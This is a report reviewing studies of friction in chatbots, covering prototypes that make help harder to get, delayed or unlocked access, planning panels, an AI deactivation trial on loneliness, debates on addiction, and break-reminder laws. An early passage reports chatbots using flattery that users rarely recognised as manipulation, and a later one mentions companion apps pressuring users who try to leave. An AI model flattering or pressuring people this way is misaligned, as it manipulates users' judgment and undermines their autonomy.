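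Some requests for emotional or executive support have right answers too. A chatbot can give the wrong dose of a sedative or the wrong deadline for a tax return, and a prompt to check might catch the mistake. But if someone asks whether a friend's short reply means the friend is angry, the chatbot can't know, and the user may never find out. A breathing exercise may or may not calm someone down, but it isn't true or false. A to-do list usually has several sensible orders, and a mediocre one that gets someone started may be better than an ideal one that takes an hour to work out. Asking the person to suggest an order first could defeat the purpose if choosing an order is the step they are stuck on.

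Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgments but may matter more, because uncritical agreement with a chatbot can affect someone's well-being and autonomy. These questions have no answer key, but researchers can partly get round this by deciding in advance that some kinds of reply are bad. In an exploratory analysis, *AI Watchdog* found that people went along with the chatbot 77% of the time when it used flattery, and flagged the flattery as manipulation only 4% of the time. But agreement isn't always flattery. When a chatbot tells a distressed person that their reaction is understandable, that may be true.

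Another approach is to look for bias. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers varied the callers' race and religion at random, so they could test whether these details affected the decisions without knowing the right response to each call. This method wouldn't work for someone deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice to leave their partner, where the worry is that the advice is wrong for that person.

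For much emotional and executive support, researchers can't directly count how often friction stops people from accepting a wrong answer or makes them reject a good one. They would have to compare later outcomes, such as whether the person calmed down or sent off the tax return, with those of similar people who got the same help without the friction.

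## What happens when friction is built into a chatbot?

Many of the experiments on AI advice used a simulated AI that made one suggestion per question. With a real chatbot, people can go back and forth or hand over a whole job. Several recent studies have tested friction in chatbots that run on real language models. The friction usually led people to do more of the work themselves, and they often remembered more of it. But it also required more effort and usually more time. In one study, people took longer with every chatbot that had friction than with no chatbot.

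### Six inconvenient chatbots

Before testing the 20-word minimum, Chen and Gero reviewed 24 papers from the past five years and found 73 designs that deliberately made an interaction harder. Most of these work in one of three ways. Some require the user to supply information, reasoning or a judgment before going on. Others delay or hide something that would normally be available at once. A third group changes the output so that the user has to do more with it. For example, one programming tutor gives students working code as scrambled blocks to put in order.

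Chen and Gero then built two prototypes of each kind, using OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

- **Eliciting a contribution.** *Think Multiplier* is the prototype with the 20-word minimum. It also limits its reply to about half the length of the prompt. *User Echo* accepts a prompt of any length, but the user must draft an answer before the chatbot replies. It then comments on the draft and adds ideas.
- **Restricting access.** *Hold Reveal* blurs the reply unless the user holds down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together. This takes both hands, so it's impractical to copy the text. *Timer Lockout* covers the reply until the user slides a timer, which uncovers it for 15 seconds. Copying is switched off.
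- **Reshaping the output.** *Less is More* replies with one sentence at a time. *Elenchus*, which takes its name from Socrates' method of questioning, never gives an answer and only asks questions.

They rejected some other ideas, such as capitalising letters at random or replacing some nouns with symbols, because people couldn't make sense of the replies. They required friction to direct effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the content of the reply, and didn't count difficulty alone as a benefit.

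### Slower than writing without a chatbot

The 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics like those in an English exam, such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. They used each prototype for one paragraph, an ordinary chatbot for another, and no AI for the eighth. After each paragraph, they rated their workload and how much the writing felt like their own. Later, they were interviewed, did 50 simple sums meant to clear their short-term memory, and then tried to reproduce what they had written.

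| | Workload (points above ordinary chatbot) | Ownership (1 to 5) | Recall (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | – | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| User Echo | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Hold Reveal | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| Less is More | 4.6 | 3.4 | 0.59 |
| Elenchus | 5.6 | 4.3 | 0.78 |
| Timer Lockout | 5.7 | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Think Multiplier | 5.7 | 3.9 | 0.61 |
| No AI | 3.4 | 4.7 | 0.88 |

All six prototypes increased users' workload and sense of ownership. All but User Echo significantly improved recall, and Elenchus closed most of the gap between using an ordinary chatbot and writing alone.

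Writing a paragraph took an average of 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about 4.5 minutes without AI. The prototypes' averages ranged from just over 5 minutes to 6.6 minutes, with Think Multiplier the slowest. Chen and Gero report no test of whether the prototypes were reliably slower than writing without AI. Frustration also rose much more with most of the prototypes than when people wrote without AI.

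For a short opinion paragraph, writing without the chatbot did better on average than any of the six frictions on speed, ownership and recall. It also took less work than every prototype except User Echo. Someone who can easily write the paragraph alone would have little reason to choose a chatbot with friction. It might make more sense for someone who can't, or who would write a worse paragraph without help. But nobody graded the paragraphs, so the study can't show whether friction improved them. No prototype significantly changed how participants rated their own performance.

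Recall matters more for a student's essay than for a routine email, because a student who can't remember their own argument probably hasn't learned much from writing it. Time spent doesn't seem to fully explain the differences in recall, since Think Multiplier took the longest but improved recall much less than Elenchus did.

In a separate test, people tried to pick out a sentence they had written from four options, one of them a paraphrase. They succeeded 63% of the time for paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot, and almost always for those written with Less is More or Elenchus. Neither of these prototypes supplied a finished paragraph. User Echo could supply one once the person had written a draft, which may be why it improved recall so little. Chen and Gero suggest that asking for a contribution at the start is not enough if the chatbot then takes over. This is plausible, but with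 24 people and one paragraph per design, the ranking of the prototypes is uncertain.

### Padding the prompt and other workarounds

Think Multiplier gives people a reason to pad their prompts, because prompts must meet a minimum length and longer ones get longer replies. Chen and Gero had expected some padding and made the prototype reject prompts that repeated a sentence more than three times. One participant instead added long strings of repeated letters ("a a a", "b b b") to otherwise ordinary requests. Another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. Better software could catch repeated letters, but it would be hard to detect whether 20 fluent words had taken any thought.

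People also complained about the exchange it offered. One described having to write 100 words to get 50 back as "not a good trade-off".

With Less is More, participants broke their requests into pieces, sending an average of 6.0 prompts per paragraph, compared with 2.1 to the ordinary chatbot. One participant asked for a thesis statement, then the first claim, an explanation of it, some evidence and finally examples. This got round the one-sentence limit, but the participant had to plan the paragraph to do it, roughly as the designers intended.

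People asked the chatbot for less when access was restricted. One participant using Hold Reveal had it summarise its reply in a paragraph and then cut that to a couple of sentences, which were easier to take in before letting go of the keys. Others stopped relying on the reply. One said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself." Chen and Gero warn against treating fewer requests for help as a sign of deeper engagement.

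Even friction that users liked could come at the wrong moment. One participant found questions from the chatbot Elenchus helpful because they suggested what to think about. Another had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting evidence, but the chatbot kept asking questions. Elenchus was designed for users who still had to work out a position.

### Should people start without the AI?

Another approach is to leave the chatbot as it is and make people wait before they can use it. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, such as "urine can make a jellyfish sting more painful." Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to come up with three ideas first. Those who started alone produced more ideas, and their ideas had less in common with the AI's. They were also more confident in their creativity and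 gave themselves more credit for the result.

Part of this follows from the study's design. An idea that someone writes down before seeing the AI's suggestions can't be copied from them, so the ideas were bound to overlap less. The people who started alone also spent longer on the task (711 seconds on average, against 575), which may have helped them think of more. Participants were told not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, so the study doesn't show that the extra ideas were good. The gains in confidence and credit are harder to explain in these ways, though they were self-reported.

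The value of starting alone also depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people act as city councillors. In the scenario, a company that had contaminated the local water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read up to seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs and a campaign group's pamphlet, and write an essay defending their decision. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot that had the documents loaded for the first third of the time, the final third, all of it or none of it.

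Essays gained points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging how trustworthy those documents were. They lost points for mistakes, repetition and invented material.

| Average essay score | Chatbot in first third | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot in final third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

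When people had 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than the group that had to wait for it. When people had 30 minutes, those who began alone had the higher averages, but no two groups differed significantly. The effect of when people got the chatbot clearly depended on how much time they had. Early access therefore seems to lose its advantage when people have time to think, but it's less certain that it makes their essays worse.

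There are other signs that having the chatbot from the start changed how people worked. Those who began alone made about two more arguments of their own with 30 minutes than with 10. For those with the chatbot from the start, the extra 20 minutes added almost none. They also looked at fewer documents while writing. In the 30-minute version, people who had the chatbot throughout could summarise about two of the seven documents afterwards, compared with three for people who never had it. Most had not asked it to write the essay. They had used it for tasks like summarising and checking facts, but Zhi and colleagues suspect that this still fixed their attention on whatever the chatbot mentioned first.

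The one clear benefit of late access was that, with enough time, participants wrote less one-sided essays than people without a chatbot while making as many arguments. One participant decided to reject the company's offer and drafted the essay before asking the chatbot for pros and cons. The final version added the financial case for accepting.

The same wait was a disadvantage for people in a hurry. In the 10-minute version, 38% of those with late access said they made little or no use of the chatbot. A company that delayed its chatbot's help for everyone would therefore hold up the users with the least time, and a chatbot often can't identify them. Asking users whether their thinking has suffered is also unreliable, because participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, even where their essays did.

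### Making people earn the text

A fixed delay slows down even people who have already thought the problem through, and others may not use the wait to think. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative at Google DeepMind. Their method, Engage-to-Unlock, makes access depend on what the user has written.

The chatbot starts in a mode called Teach-me, which helps users develop their ideas but doesn't write the text for them. A second mode, Tell-me, will write the text, but it becomes available only once the user's draft states a position and makes at least one claim in support of it. Another language model checks the draft for both, and a ring on the screen shows progress. A complete position and a complete supporting claim each fill half the ring, and an incomplete version of either fills a quarter.

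The analysis covered 398 people, who each wrote at least 200 words about the four-day working week using summaries of four sources. Then, without AI, they judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages contained a planted error. The researchers randomly assigned people to the first three groups, which wrote with no AI, with an ordinary chatbot that had Tell-me from the start, or with Engage-to-Unlock.

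People using Engage-to-Unlock might do better than those with the ordinary chatbot simply because they see the generated text later. To control for this, Su and colleagues added a time-matched group. They paired each participant in it with someone who had used Engage-to-Unlock, and opened Tell-me at the same point in the session, regardless of what the new participant had written. Since both groups waited equally long, any difference between them should, in principle, come from requiring people to contribute.

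| Average per person | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay matching chatbot text word for word | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, Engage-to-Unlock led people to send more than twice as many prompts and copy less of the text. They spent nearly five minutes longer writing and reported more effort, but then judged the passages nearly five minutes faster, so the total time was almost the same.

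However, they were not significantly better at judging the passages. Overall accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups. When people using Engage-to-Unlock spotted a flawed passage, they identified the type of error correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for people using the ordinary chatbot. But these percentages cover only the flaws that people caught, which may have differed between the groups. People caught and correctly diagnosed 44% of all the flawed passages with Engage-to-Unlock and 38% with the ordinary chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance.

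Several other hoped-for benefits did not appear. People using Engage-to-Unlock felt no more ownership of their essays, control or satisfaction than those using the ordinary chatbot. Their essays were about as long and contained fewer counterclaims. But they didn't report more frustration or more disruption to their writing. This reaction was much milder than the one most of Chen and Gero's prototypes provoked, perhaps because Teach-me was available to help from the start.

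### Did the contribution matter, or only the wait?

The time-matched and Engage-to-Unlock groups had similar results. Both spent about 28 minutes writing, copied about a quarter of the essay, reported similar effort, and caught and diagnosed about the same share of flawed passages. Compared with the delay alone, tying access to the user's own contribution seems to have led people to send about two more prompts and judge the passages nearly three minutes faster.

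Even these differences are uncertain, because problems with the comparison make it hard to say how much effect the contribution itself had. Su and colleagues recruited the time-matched group later, so people were not randomly assigned to the groups. Of its 94 members, 34 handed in their essays without getting access to Tell-me. Twelve of them finished before it was due to open, eight were paired with people who had never unlocked it, and a software fault stopped the timer at 20 minutes for the other 14.

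The data from the other 60 show that making people wait does not ensure they think. When Tell-me opened for them, only 22 had written a position and a supporting claim, and 16 had written nothing.

Perhaps people using Engage-to-Unlock benefited mainly from the tutor in Teach-me mode, and the lock mattered less. The ordinary chatbot lacked this mode, while both groups that had to wait could use it throughout. People using Engage-to-Unlock sent 81% of their prompts in Teach-me mode, and of the 98 who unlocked Tell-me, fewer than half ever used it. Testing this explanation would require a group that could use both modes from the start.

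Su and colleagues suggest that people judged the passages faster because they had already done more of the thinking while writing. But the group without AI did all of its own thinking and still took 21 minutes, only slightly less than the group with the ordinary chatbot. This doesn't fit their explanation well, although the researchers didn't directly test the comparison.

The researchers also disabled copying between the study's website and other windows to discourage people from using another chatbot. But a company that put Engage-to-Unlock in its own product couldn't stop users from opening a competitor's chatbot.

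### Planning before the chatbot writes

Friction can also help with the work it demands. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested an interface at Microsoft that guides people through planning a document before the AI drafts it. (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, which includes setting goals and planning.)

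When someone makes a request, a panel appears with fields for the document's message, intended reader, desired effect on that reader, main purpose and scope. A second panel then offers ways to analyse the problem, structures for the document and points to consider. A language model generates these controls to suit the request, so people can choose and edit options instead of planning from scratch.

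The main analysis covered 297 people in the US, who each wrote two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. One was about whether a city should give its employees a four-day week, and the other about how a company should introduce hybrid work. About half had the planning panels for their first brief, and nobody had them for the second, so the researchers could see whether any benefit lasted.

The first briefs were better when people had the panels. The difference was small, 0.09 points, when a language model marked the briefs on a scale from 1 to 4, but it was 0.44 when human raters marked a sample of 107. Better presentation may explain part of the larger figure, because the human raters saw the original formatting while the model saw plain text, and an early check found that people with the panels used more headings. The model's marks also covered a narrower range, so its figure may be too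 low.

Some of the benefit carried over to the second brief. People who had used the panels scored 0.07 points higher when rated by the model and 0.43 higher when rated by people, although they no longer spent extra time. Their prompts also set clearer goals and divided the work into steps more often, scoring 14.4 out of 39 on average, compared with 11.1 for the others. But the second brief came straight after the first, so the study doesn't show whether the habit would last for weeks.

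It certainly didn't take hold in everyone. For the second brief, 40% of all participants pasted in much of the task's own wording as a prompt, even though the researchers had offered a £20 bonus for the best briefs. This includes 37% of those who had just used the planning panels. (The researchers gave these prompts a score of zero, which is one reason the averages are so low.)

Three days later, people who had used the panels were also more likely to remember what their briefs had been about. For the first brief, 65% remembered the topic, compared with 46% of the others. For the second, it was 54% compared with 38%. Only 159 people answered this survey, and remembering that a brief was about a four-day week doesn't show that someone remembers its argument.

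People who used the panels took 27.8 minutes to write the first brief, compared with 16.4 minutes for those who didn't. Panel users also reported a higher mental load (4.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0), rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. The difference in mental load largely disappeared once the panels were removed.

Kewenig and colleagues conclude that people may undervalue help that feels like hard work. That may be so, but spending 11 more minutes to improve a brief by 0.09 points isn't obviously worthwhile. The extra time is easier to justify if the human raters' scores are more accurate or if the better habits last. Given the low ratings, many people would probably skip the panels if they could.

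### Where the extra effort went

Users most clearly put effort into the task when the chatbot left some of the composing to them. Elenchus made people build their own argument, and Less is More made them decide what each sentence should do. Starting alone had a similar effect in experiments by Qin and colleagues and by Zhi and colleagues, as long as people had enough time. With Engage-to-Unlock, people also worked longer on their essays and copied less, though it is unclear whether the lock or the tutor was responsible. User Echo directed effort to the task at first and increased workload and frustration the least of the six prototypes, but it then let people take a finished answer.

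With Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout, much more of the users' effort went into operating the interface. These prototypes caused the largest increases in physical demand, and one participant described being occupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" when the text disappeared. Yet both improved recall, and Timer Lockout did so more than any other prototype except Elenchus. This may be because neither let people copy the reply easily, so they had to write the paragraph themselves. If so, a chatbot that only blocked copying might improve recall about as much, without the slider or the awkward combination of keys.

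Think Multiplier and Microsoft's planning panels fall in between. A 20-word minimum can make someone explain what they want or just type "a" repeatedly. The panels' questions covered goals and structure, which are part of the task, but much of the extra load came from dealing with the AI. People found the AI harder to prompt and manage, and felt more rushed and stressed. They didn't find the topic significantly more demanding or report significantly more effort in developing their arguments.

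All of these studies used writing or other knowledge work that participants had agreed to do for payment. None tested people who wanted to calm down or who had been putting off a task of their own for weeks, which limits how far the distinction between task and interface applies to such people. Directing effort toward forming an argument makes sense in an essay, because researchers want people to keep doing that part, but directing effort toward planning makes less sense when someone is stuck on planning.

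Engage-to-Unlock also depends on knowing what counts as a useful contribution. An argumentative essay needs a position and a reason, so software can check for both before it offers to write. It's much less clear what someone who is overwhelmed at a swimming pool should have to contribute before a chatbot helps them.

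## Are people better off when they use chatbots less?

Session-level friction, such as a break reminder or a daily limit, is usually meant to get people to use a chatbot less. That helps only if using it less is good for them. In the most direct test so far, regular users went without AI assistants for two weeks. They became slightly less lonely and saw more people, but their mood and general well-being didn't measurably improve. Most of them used AI for work, so the result is weak evidence about people who use it to calm down or get started on a task.

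### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a Stanford-led study, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. The one-day break was meant to make both groups feel they were in the same kind of study. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

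Participants answered questions about their mood, well-being and social lives before, during and after the two weeks. The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary).

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |
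| Sense of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of contact in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

These effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a person of average loneliness is less lonely than half of the other participants. An improvement of 0.10 would make that person less lonely than about 54% of them, and an improvement of 0.16 less lonely than about 57%. Neither mood nor broader well-being changed significantly during the two weeks or afterwards. The Danish teenagers who cut back on social media didn't feel better either.

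Participants mostly used chatbots for work, yet they were less lonely without them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because asking for help is often a reason to talk to someone, and a chatbot removes that reason. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. But only 7.7% of the written answers about social life mentioned turning to people in place of AI, and about as many mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Overall, 42% of the answers described better social interactions, 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed ones.

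### How much weight can the result bear?

The main effect on loneliness is statistically significant but still uncertain. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise, but a second study of the same size could well miss an effect this small.

Participants also knew which group they were in, and they rated their own loneliness. Those who had agreed to two weeks without AI may have expected to become more sociable, or made an effort to be. They could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the control group. At the end of the two weeks, 74% of the control group completed the survey, compared with 86% of the other group. The researchers adjusted for this difference and got similar estimates, but such adjustments can't fully account for people who left for reasons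 the surveys didn't measure.

Of the participants in the 14-day group who reached the end, 81% had fully complied. The main analysis also included those who cheated, so complete abstinence might have had a somewhat larger effect.

It is also unclear why the reduction in loneliness lasted. Two weeks after the block ended, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the control group did, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was not significant. Perhaps the break changed some people's social habits, and those habits outlasted the change in AI use. That would differ from the one sec logs, where the benefit disappeared soon after people switched off the pauses.

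The effect did not depend on how many minutes a day people had been using AI. It was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, possibly because AI had become a bigger part of their routines. If so, a limit based on daily minutes might target the wrong people.

### Are heavy users lonelier because of the chatbot?

A daily limit makes most sense if long use causes the harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of a four-week trial, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. They also socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence and compulsive use. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot.

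Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 finished the trial. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. According to the study's revised abstract, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use.

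An earlier version of the paper reported that voice users were less lonely than text users after adjusting for time spent. But whether people got voice or text influenced how long they talked, so this adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. For example, it compares a text user who chose to chat for a long time with a voice user who did so partly because the voice was engaging.

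The difference in time allows a rough check on whether longer use causes loneliness. People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, over 40% more than those with text. If longer use made people lonelier, the expressive-voice group should have ended up lonelier than the text group, unless the voice itself made up for it. The trial detected no such difference, but this is a weak test because the groups' average use differed by less than two minutes a day.

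Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be credited to the chatbot, because every participant used one and the decline might have come from holidays or the season.

People who are already lonely may simply use chatbots more. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void* describes a study in which students were more likely to turn to a chatbot for support when they felt lonely or were in a bad mood. Students who frequently did this did not necessarily become lonelier over time. Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (2026), a digest on an app maker's website, summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which using chatbots socially predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later use.

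The longest study of committed users found signs of harm. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other people. But someone who is losing friends for another reason might both feel worse and keep turning to the chatbot. Only 37% of participants answered the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction for this relies on assumptions about who dropped out.

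### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Other experiments have instead given people a chatbot and compared them with people who did something else. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

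Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had more impact on their social lives. The measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so more impact did not necessarily mean more harm. Participants were also not randomly assigned to see the chatbot as more or less humanlike, so those who saw it as more humanlike may have differed in other ways.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app with an AI chatbot, in a six-week trial with students. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster in the group with the app. The researchers suspect this was partly because the app encouraged students to do things with or for other people, such as expressing gratitude.

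Zhao and colleagues cite Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) as also finding little change in well-being over a period of weeks.

These trials don't contradict the deactivation experiment. Ten minutes a day with an unfamiliar chatbot may do little to someone's social life, while a tool they have used for two years may have replaced many small conversations. But the trials make it hard to argue that chatbot use is generally bad for people, and the Flourish trial suggests that what the chatbot encourages people to do matters. If using AI less helps people because they see others more, a chatbot could suggest calling a friend without making itself harder to use. Zhao and colleagues, who don't consider complete abstinence practical or desirable, would similarly like AI assistants to support contact between people.

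### Is heavy use an addiction?

The case for making people cut back would be stronger if heavy users were addicted, since they might then need help to stop. But a review of 12 studies by the psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues found that the studies showed neither true attachment to chatbots or robots nor a distinct behavioural addiction, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

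The reviewers used strict definitions. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, goes to them for comfort when distressed, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and feels distress at separation. Liking someone or seeing them often isn't enough. Problematic use involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance doesn't meet either definition by itself.

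The records of the review's original database search were lost, and although the team later checked every study it included, the set is not exhaustive. The review also combined studies of physical robots with studies of chatbots, and its literature search ended in 2025. It therefore shows that researchers hadn't demonstrated addiction, but some people may still be addicted.

Some users describe chatbot use that resembles addiction. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* covers an analysis of 318 online posts that found all six usual components of behavioural addiction. Some posters, for example, had tried to stop and gone back days or weeks later. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes similar reports, most commonly from people immersed in fictional roleplay. We can't tell from such posts how common the problem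 is, and finding six components across 318 posts doesn't mean that any one person had all six.

Some of the components are also weaker evidence of lost control than others. "Mood modification" covers turning to a chatbot during stress or loneliness to feel better, which anyone who uses one for emotional regulation does. Distress at losing access is ambiguous too. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a feeling of "incompleteness" when people can't reach an AI system, which some researchers interpret as a sign of a deeper emotional bond. But someone who depends on a chatbot to organise their day would have a practical reason to be upset. Repeated failed attempts to quit are better evidence of lost control.

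Time spent is a poor substitute for any of these signs. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing distress. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion study to the four-week trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations. Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode showed more of these cues than other voice users. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never showed most of the cues, while a small number showed them in over half of their conversations. A time limit would restrict many people whose long sessions had nothing to do with their feelings.

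Friction could help someone who keeps trying and failing to quit, whether or not psychologists would call them addicted, so designers can add it before this dispute is settled.

### A block is not a pause

Even if the deactivation experiment's finding about loneliness is correct, it doesn't show that friction would have the same effect. A block prevents all use, whereas a pause makes each use take a little more effort and lets people decide whether to continue. The people who are deterred by a pause may not be the ones who would benefit from using chatbots less.

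The average effect of a pause depends on which users it deters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking a chatbot makes nine out of ten users 2 points less lonely and the tenth 8 points lonelier. Average loneliness falls by 1 point, so an experiment like Zhao and colleagues' would find that the block helps. A pause that deters only the nine would lower average loneliness by 1.8 points, but one that deters only the tenth would raise it by 0.8 points. The result for the block is compatible with either outcome.

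The more likely outcome depends on why people give up. A pause might mostly prevent idle questions, much as it prevented quick checks on phones, or it might mostly deter people who are too exhausted or overwhelmed for an extra step.

The block also removed the obvious alternatives. With 36 AI sites unavailable, someone who wanted a recipe had more reason to ask a relative. If only ChatGPT added a pause, someone put off by it might switch to Claude or Gemini or use a search engine. In either case they would talk to no more people than before.

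The participants decided once, in exchange for money, to go without AI for a fixed period. Users who encounter friction have to decide again each time, and they aren't paid. A person could manage two weeks without a chatbot and still dismiss every break reminder, or could welcome an occasional reminder but be unable to work for two weeks without the chatbot.

### What about people who rely on it?

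Few of the participants in the deactivation experiment appear to have relied on AI for emotional support. Over 84% said productivity was their most frequent reason for using it, and a fifth said they had never used it socially. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would tend to exclude anyone who felt they couldn't cope without it.

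The proposed explanation for the benefit may not apply to them either. Someone who can no longer ask a chatbot may ask a friend, but only if they have one they are willing to ask. Without ChatGPT, the autistic users in Ma and colleagues' study who feared wearing out the people they loved might see more of those people, or they might keep their distress to themselves.

Some evidence suggests that people can be hurt when they lose a chatbot against their will. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, covers studies of people whose companion chatbot changed or disappeared after an update or a mass deletion. Replika users described grief, helplessness and "losing a lifeline". These people lost a particular companion without warning, which is very different from a six-second pause, and their reactions don't show that the relationship had been good for them. But because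 people can react this way, results from paid volunteers are a poor guide to what happens when a company restricts access for everyone.

People in the experiment spent about as long working without AI as with it, which is mildly reassuring for those who use chatbots for executive support. But time spent working doesn't show how much they finished. Someone with executive dysfunction could spend the same four hours at a desk without starting their tax return. Two weeks after the block ended, the 14-day group reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group. Doing things without help may have built confidence in people who could manage it, but the researchers didn't report whether this was also true of those who had used AI to get started.

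A direct test would randomly assign people who already rely on a chatbot for support to use it with or without a pause, and track their loneliness over several months and whether they got the help they came for. Phang and colleagues believe companies should run experiments on emotional well-being only with users who have given informed consent. That rule is sensible, but the people who most fear losing access may be the least likely to volunteer.

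## Do break reminders and "not human" notices reduce dependence?

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT that appear during long sessions and that users can dismiss. New York and California now require companies to remind some users of companion chatbots every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. There is little evidence that these notices make people less dependent, and two researchers argue that they could make some people feel worse. A three-hour timer also misses people who use a chatbot often but briefly. There is a better case for stopping companion apps from pressuring people who are trying to leave.

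### What the laws require

| | Who gets a notice | When | What it must say |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users of AI companions | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours of continued use | The user is not communicating with a human |
| California, known minors | Users the company knows are minors | By default, at least every three hours of continued use | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
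| California, everyone else | Users of any companion that would lead a reasonable person to think it was human | No set interval | The chatbot is not human |
| China (draft only) | Users of human-like AI services | After two hours in a row | An alert about the length of use |

New York's rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), took effect on 5 November 2025. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The notice it requires doesn't have to mention a break.

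California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025. An earlier version would have required a notice to every user at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires the three-hour notices only for known minors. Adults must be notified only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. The law doesn't say how to apply this test, and Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that cautious companies may want to give the notice anyway. Users harmed by a violation can sue, unlike in New York.

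SB 243 also doesn't make clear when the three hours start again. It refers to "continuing" interactions but doesn't define them, so a company could arguably restart the count whenever a user stops for lunch.

The law covers more than its name suggests. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT seems to fall within the definition, since people use it for much more than work. Trade groups complained about the law's breadth while the bill was before the legislature.

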